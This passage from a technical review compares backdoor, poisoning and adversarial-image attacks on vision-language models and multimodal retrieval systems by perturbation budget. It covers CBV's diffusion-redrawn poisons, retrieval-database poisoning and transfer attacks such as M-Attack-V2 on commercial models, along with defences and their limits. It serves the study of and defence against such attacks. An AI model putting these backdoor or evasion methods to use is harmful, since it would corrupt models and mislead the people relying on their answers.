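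STRIP-P missed the attack when the hidden question called for the same kind of answer as the user's request, because the output changed with the blended picture. It caught the attack when the kinds of answer differed, for example when a request for a caption produced only the name of an object. A second defence, ONION-R, deletes words that make a sentence improbable. It cut the success rate of an older attack, which inserts a fixed sentence, from 98.2% to 1.8%, but removed nothing from Phantasia's fluent answers.

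Neither defence tries to remove the noise from the image. Tran and Nguyen didn't test JPEG compression, blurring or denoising, all of which could weaken this trigger. They also point out that poor light and warm camera sensors produce similar noise, so ordinary photographs might set off the backdoor, but they didn't test naturally noisy photographs. If such photographs do set it off, an attacker would need an ε above the level of normal camera noise, or the backdoor would activate by accident and reveal the attack.

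### CBV: poisons redrawn by a diffusion model

In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can only publish a poisoned dataset and cannot change any existing caption. This setting is stricter than Shadowcast's, where the attacker writes new texts that match the images.

CBV's trigger is a single perturbation that works on any picture. A norm bound limits its size, but the paper doesn't give the bound's value. For the training images, CBV uses a diffusion model to redraw part of each picture so that its features resemble those of a triggered image while the picture still fits its caption. CBV doesn't add the trigger to these images directly.

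Guo and colleagues state a limit on visual distance when they define the problem, but their procedure doesn't enforce one. It uses a mask to select the most important region of the picture and redraws that region with no cap on pixel changes. Everything outside the region stays identical to the original.

The changes are large for this literature. Average PSNR ranged from 22.8 to 24.0 dB, depending on the network that chose the mask, with LPIPS between 0.25 and 0.28 and SSIM between 0.70 and 0.71. Even the best PSNR is just below the lowest value that a budget of 16/255 allows. It implies a typical change of 16 steps over the whole image, more than three times DPOison-VL's, and the change inside the mask must be larger.

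Guo and colleagues crafted the poisons with CLIP and Stable Diffusion 1.4, without using any of the victim models. They then trained four vision-language models on data with a 5% poison rate and counted how often a triggered picture of people made the model mention a dog:

| Victim | Captioning | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.8% | 84.9% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.8% | 85.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 87.7% | 85.6% |
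| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.1% | 83.6% |

LLaVA-1.5 has a CLIP encoder, so its result is weak evidence that the poisons transfer. MiniGPT-v2 has a different encoder and was about equally vulnerable, which is better evidence.

Five older clean-label attacks, designed for image or video classifiers, succeeded less than 15% of the time in the same tests. Guo and colleagues set these attacks' "perturbation rate" to 0.1 without giving a unit. On a 0 to 1 pixel scale, that would be 25.5/255, already a generous budget. The older attacks also have different objectives, so the comparison doesn't show that CBV succeeded more often because it changed the images more.

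CBV's strength depended heavily on the poison rate. Its success rate on LLaVA-1.5 rose from about 60% at a 2% poison rate to close to 80% at 4%, but higher poison rates reduced the model's performance on clean images. The choice of trigger mattered less. In a captioning test, the optimised perturbation succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a patch and 74.2% for simple noise.

Guo and colleagues varied how strongly the triggered image and its text guided the diffusion model, but not the norm bound on the trigger. Attack success rose with stronger guidance, peaked and then declined, while SSIM kept falling, so guidance past the peak degraded the images without making the attack more successful. Oddly, LPIPS scores indicated that the more heavily guided images were closer to the originals.

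Four backdoor defences did little against CBV. One of them, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model, detected about 30% of the backdoors. None of the tests compressed or resized the images.

### Altered images in a retrieval database

In some systems, a retriever searches a database for records that match the user's question and passes them to a vision-language model, which uses them to answer. An attacker can influence the answer without any training by adding an image to the database. Because the retriever's encoder is fixed in this attack, ε again limits how far the image's features can move.

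Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, attacked databases of document pages with a single altered image, and they did vary the budget. With CLIP as the retriever and a small model called SmolVLM writing the answers, the attack was almost perfect from 8/255 upwards. They used 8/255 everywhere else. (Their printed formula caps each optimisation step instead of the total change, which is probably a slip.)

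That sweep covers only the most vulnerable retriever. When the attacker tried to make one image rank first for every possible question, the success rate was 90% to 98% on CLIP and zero on two newer retrievers, ColPali and GME. Shereen and colleagues suggest that CLIP places all questions in one region of its feature space, so a single image can be near them all, while the newer retrievers have no such region. If so, a larger ε might not help against the newer retrievers, because no point in their feature space would be near every question.

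Images crafted on other models never reached the top five results on an unseen retriever. Shereen and colleagues didn't repeat this transfer test at a larger budget, and they left JPEG compression to future work.

*FAIRP* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cap on perturbation size with penalties on LPIPS and on abrupt variation in the perturbation. The attacker adds three unrelated images per question, which push useful records out of the retrieval results. The system captions these images itself, and the attacker knows both the retriever and the captioning model. The attack succeeded in 77.6% of eligible cases on average, with a PSNR of 31.1 dB and an LPIPS of 0.083.

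In 100 cases where the attack had succeeded, the poisoned images were mildly processed without being crafted again. The attack still worked in 93 cases after JPEG compression at quality 85, 95 after a slight blur, 96 after a 3% crop, and 74 after shrinking to 90% and enlarging again. Switching to a different retriever weakened the attack far more, with poisoned images appearing among the top three results for only 3% of questions.

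Adding more poisoned images raised the attack's success rate without any further change to the pixels. With one retriever, the rate rose from 22.8% with one poisoned image to 95.2% with three, although at least one poisoned image had reached the top three results every time.

Other retrieval attacks limit something other than ε. *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (2025), for instance, restricts which part of a page may change, down to a margin one pixel wide, so its results cannot be compared with others by ε.

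| Attack | Limit on visible change | Victim | Success | Tests at other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Nguyen | L-infinity cap, value not given | BLIP, visual questions | 73.1% | None |
| Guo and colleagues | Trigger: norm bound, value not given. Poisons: region only | Four vision-language models | 84% to 88% | None for the bound |
| Shereen and colleagues | 8/255 | CLIP retriever, one target question | Retrieved first every time | Near-perfect from 8/255 on CLIP |
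| Ju and colleagues | Penalties, no cap | Three retrievers, four answering models | 77.6% | None |

### Realistic pictures in place of a pixel cap

Guo and colleagues dropped the pixel cap because capped noise can still be visible, especially against plain backgrounds. A diffusion model can put a large change into fur, folds or shadows, where it looks like part of the scene. Such a change may also survive compression and purification better, since those methods preserve ordinary image content. *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in retrieval, where purification worked against perturbed clean-label images but did little against mismatched image-text pairs, which don't depend on a faint perturbation. CBV's poisons might also survive purification better, but its trigger is still a small perturbation that input processing could remove.

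Generated images also worked where pixel noise had failed in the document experiments. Shereen and colleagues asked two commercial models to draw an image that the system would retrieve for a given question. Gemini 2.5 Flash's images ranked first in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the retriever, and GPT-5's in 20% to 40%. GPT-5's images were better at producing the attacker's answer. The images contained readable text, which gives some support to the claim that attackers turn to visible changes when the target model is unknown. But the experiments didn't test transfer with noise above 8/255, so they don't show that stronger noise would have failed.

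*Vis-Poison* (2026) describes an attack that realistically edits a small detail in a relevant photograph so that it supports a false answer. The attacker needs no access to the retriever or the answering model. The edit adds no visible noise, but a person who knows the subject can see that the detail is wrong. The attack also needs a fact that a picture can show, and Ju and colleagues classed 801 of their 1,000 test questions as non-visual, such as who created an artwork or when a building was constructed.

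Without a cap, the change to the image has no guaranteed limit. Guo and colleagues claim that the results look natural, but they support this with example pictures and didn't run a viewer study. A person who sees only the poisoned image may well accept it, but a curator with a copy of the original could find a redrawn region by subtracting the two images.

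## Epsilon sweeps from attacks on already trained vision-language models

Varying ε in a poisoning experiment takes a lot of compute, because each new budget means crafting another set of poisons and training another model on them. An attack on an already trained model needs no training; the attacker alters one image, shows it to the model and reads the answer. Testing five budgets therefore takes little more compute than making five altered images. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026), making one altered image took about 100 seconds on a single data-centre graphics card.

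Many attacks on trained vision-language models move an image's features towards those of a target image under an L-infinity cap, and Shadowcast crafts its poisons the same way. An epsilon sweep on a trained model therefore gives a rough idea of how closely a poison's features can match the target's at each budget.

An attack on a finished model needs one altered image to work once, but a poison has to change the model's weights, in competition with clean examples of the same concept, until the model misreads unaltered photographs. A budget that works against a finished model may therefore be too small for a poison. It may also be larger than a poison needs, because the effects of poisoned images add up. Shadowcast partly made up for weaker poisons by using more of them, whereas an attack on a finished model fails if its single image gets only halfway to its target. Sweeps on finished models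 are thus a better guide to the shape of the curve than to the ε at which a poison starts to work.

### Four open models, four different curves

Zini, Addad and Kapusta paired 1,000 photographs at random with other photographs. They altered the first picture in each pair until its features moved towards those of the second, with full access to the victim's image encoder. The attack succeeded if the model's one-sentence description fitted the second picture, according to a separate language model. The paper gives ε on a pixel scale from 0 to 1:

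| Budget as published | Steps out of 255 | Granite-Vision | FastVLM | Qwen2.5-VL | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 41.2% | 26.4% | 9.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.10 | 25.5 | 47.1% | 27.7% | 20.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.20 | 51 | 45.9% | 29.5% | 25.0% | 1.6% |

Quadrupling the budget added about 5 points on Granite-Vision, 16 on Qwen2.5-VL and nothing on Phi-3.5-Vision, so the curve depends on the model. Even the smallest budget is well above 8/255, so the steep part of the Granite-Vision curve probably lies below the tested range. The optimiser may also have contributed to the plateaus. It ran for 50 steps at every budget, and the paper gives no step size, so it may not have used all of the larger budgets.

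In the untargeted test, where any wrong description counted as a success, the attack worked on at least 93% of images for each of the four models at the smallest budget. On Phi-3.5-Vision, it pushed the features away from the original but almost never to the chosen target. Zini and colleagues take the low targeted rate as a sign of robustness, but it could also be a fault of the attack, since models expose different internal features and the researchers had to adapt their program to each one. The targeted rates are the relevant ones for Shadowcast, because its feature-collision poison has to reach a chosen concept. Anti-DreamBooth is closer to the untargeted test because it only has to spoil the result.

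Random pairing makes the task hard, because the attack may have to turn a dog in a meadow into a bedside lamp. The failed car-to-banana replication of Shadowcast at 8/255 may have faced the same difficulty, since its developers blamed the distance between the two concepts. That explanation fits the 9.2% success rate at nearly 13/255 on a small version of Qwen2.5-VL, one of the two models attacked in the replication. The rise to 20.9% suggests that a larger budget might have helped the replication. The comparison is loose, though, because the original Shadowcast attack optimised each image for 2,000 steps instead of 50.

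### The first sweeps and the compromise at 8/255

Sweeps of ε on these models go back at least to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which introduced the AttackVLM attack. That paper compared budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64 out of 255 and found that stronger attacks reduced image quality, as measured by LPIPS.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *InstructTA*, used the same five budgets and reported success rates. Their attacker knows the victim's image encoder but neither its language model nor the question that the user will ask. GPT-4 guesses a plausible question, and the attack then matches the features that matter for answering it. These are the results on BLIP-2, an early open vision-language model:

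| Budget (out of 255) | Success | Points gained per extra step of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7% | – |
| 4 | 34.9% | 11.1 |
| 8 | 51.9% | 4.3 |
| 16 | 60.5% | 1.1 |
| 64 | 60.4% | 0 |

The curve rises and levels off much as the linear threshold example predicts and as Anti-DreamBooth's training-time sweep did. It plateaus at about 60%, and some of the remaining failures are unrelated to ε. InstructTA generates its target image by prompting Stable Diffusion with the desired answer. In one failed case, the prompt described two giraffes with a man and a woman, but the generated picture showed three giraffes and one man. Matching that picture's features perfectly would still have produced the wrong answer.

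Wang and colleagues say the changes at 16 and 64 are visible, and they suggest 8 as a compromise. At 8 the attack keeps about six sevenths of its maximum success. At 64 the PSNR floor is 12.0 dB, 18 dB lower than at 8.

Attack success at a given epsilon depends on more than the image encoder. InstructTA's success rate at 8/255 was 51.9% on BLIP-2, 30.0% on InstructBLIP and 16.4% on MiniGPT-4, although all three share an image encoder. On three models with other encoders, it was between 3.7% and 10.3%, even though one part of the attack still used each victim model's own encoder.

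A year later, Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, tested a black-box attacker, who crafted the images on a CLIP model without any knowledge of the victims. Their sweep reports CLIP scores, which measure how similar the victim's answer is to the target text, instead of success rates:

| Victim | Unaltered images | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 44.2 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 82.5 |
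| SmallCap | 48.1 | 67.2 | 67.4 | 68.0 |
| Unidiffuser | 40.2 | 75.2 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 44.6 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 49.3 |
| LLaVA, 13 billion parameters | 44.3 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 46.0 |

(The paper's appendix prints 84.2 for ViECap at 16/255, but the five scores behind that average give 82.4.)

The flat rows have different causes. On ViECap, the attack already succeeded on 98.4% of images at 8/255, so it had almost no room to improve. On the larger LLaVA, it succeeded on only 12.3%, and quadrupling the budget raised the score by 0.2. Extra perturbation doesn't seem to make up for an unfamiliar model in this case.

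However, CLIP scores are a coarse measure of success. In the InstructTA sweep, the CLIP score rose by less than one point on this scale as epsilon rose from 8 to 16, while the success rate rose by 8.6 points. The flat scores in *Chain of Attack* could therefore hide a modest gain in success rate.

Xie and colleagues also recommend a budget of about 8/255, because above that the LPIPS distance keeps growing while the scores hardly change. Their table has no budget below 8/255, so it can't show where the attack begins to work. In the one example they print at several budgets, the captions come close to the target text only at 8/255 and above.

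Gains from a larger ε can taper off even when one perturbation has to work on every image, which is harder than fitting it to a single image. *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024) reports that attack success on image-to-text retrieval generally rose with ε, but more slowly between 12/255 and 16/255.

### A larger cap that produced worse images

*VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) alters photographs to protect privacy. It changes the picture so that little of the encoder's attention goes to the area containing a chosen object. The model is then supposed to overlook that object and describe the rest normally.

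The main experiments have no perturbation budget. In a separate test, the researchers added a cap of 20/255 or 0.2, which is 51/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They then asked each model whether the object was in the picture:

| Cap | BLIP-2: object detected | BLIP-2: LPIPS | InstructBLIP: object detected | InstructBLIP: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/255 | 30.8% | 0.039 | 39.6% | 0.039 |
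| 0.2 | 12.2% | 0.175 | 7.9% | 0.387 |
| None | 6.1% | 0.097 | 10.5% | 0.127 |

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues conclude that a larger budget doesn't necessarily make the object harder to detect, but their results support a narrower claim. Raising the cap from 20/255 to 0.2 hid the object much more often on both models, but it damaged the rest of the description. On InstructBLIP, one measure of similarity between the captions before and after the attack fell from 0.29 to 0.18. Removing the cap raised it to 0.30 and made the images look closer to the originals, but the object became slightly easier to detect.

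The researchers attribute this to image texture, which makes the right budget vary from region to region. A high uniform cap lets the optimiser settle on strong noise in flat areas, where it is easiest to see.

That is a good explanation for the poor image quality, but not for why removing the cap weakened the effect on InstructBLIP. Any image allowed under a cap is also allowed without one, so a perfect search could never do worse uncapped. The reversal must come from the search. VIP stops altering a picture as soon as the model no longer detects the object, which may also be why the uncapped images changed less than those made under the 0.2 cap.

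### Closed commercial models at 4, 8 and 16

The makers of commercial models keep their image encoders secret, so an attacker has to craft images on open surrogate models. For a long time this rarely worked. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found that the perturbations in earlier methods' failed attacks resembled uniform noise without recognisable detail. In many of these failures, the models gave vague answers containing words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

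At each step, M-Attack takes a random crop of the image, enlarges it and moves its features towards those of the target, using three CLIP models at once. This concentrates the changes around the main objects. M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

A successor, M-Attack-V2, averages over several crops at each step and uses a different set of surrogates. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* compares the two attacks at three budgets on newer models from OpenAI, xAI and Google:

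| Victim | M-Attack at 4/255 | at 8/255 | at 16/255 | M-Attack-V2 at 4/255 | at 8/255 | at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 23% | 40% | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8% | 18% | 40% | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6% | 12% | 24% | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Grok 4.7 | 24% | 75% | 95% | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 47% | 88% | 20% | 69% | 94% |

M-Attack-V2 gained between 39 and 55 points on the GPT-6 models when the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, but on Grok 4.7 it had almost reached its maximum at 8/255. Changing the method could help as much as doubling the budget. M-Attack-V2 at 8/255 beat the original M-Attack at 16/255 on every model except Gemini. The older AttackVLM never exceeded 3% on any of the five models, so quadrupling its budget made almost no difference.

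Small differences in the table mean little, because each figure is based on only 100 pairs of images. At 16/255, the table lists M-Attack-V2's success rate as 58% on GPT-6 Luna and 68% on GPT-6 Astra, but the paper's main comparison reports 76% and 60% at the same budget. The apparent gain on Luna between 8/255 and 16/255 is smaller than the 18-point difference between its two results at 16/255. The definition of success is also generous, since a partial match with the target description is enough. When an answer had to contain all of the target's keywords, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on only 15% to 21% of images on the GPT-6 models at 16/255.

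Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, extended the range to 32/255. Their attack's average success on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash was 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. Success was still rising at the largest budget, whereas InstructTA, which was built with knowledge of the victim's encoder, levelled off at a much smaller one. The linear example predicts this shift towards larger budgets when only part of the perturbation's effect carries over to the victim. Among attacks on already trained models, this result is the best support for the claim that not knowing the encoder leads attackers to use larger perturbations.

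The choice of surrogates mattered more than the budget. When Yuan and colleagues kept ε at 16/255 but crafted the images on one CLIP model instead of three, success fell from about 45% to 6% on GPT-5.4 and from about 77% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6. For M-Attack-V2, adding two surrogates of other types raised success on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points at the same ε.

Results at a given ε also become outdated quickly. At 16/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 99% of images against GPT-4o and 100% against GPT-5 (at its lowest reasoning setting), but on about 60% against GPT-6 Astra. Part of that drop may come from a change of judge, since GPT-4o scored the older models' answers and GPT-6.1 Sol scored the newer models' answers.

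Preprocessing tests exist only for the older models, with M-Attack-V2 at 16/255:

| Processing before the model sees the image | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| DiffPure, light | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| DiffPure, strong | 7% | 6% | 8% |

JPEG compression weakened the attack much less than it weakened Anti-DreamBooth at quality 70. The larger budget may be one reason. Optimising over enlarged crops may be another, because a change that works at several magnifications can't depend on the exact value of each pixel. Strong purification defeated the attack on all three models, and the paper doesn't test whether the attack would have survived with a budget above 16/255.
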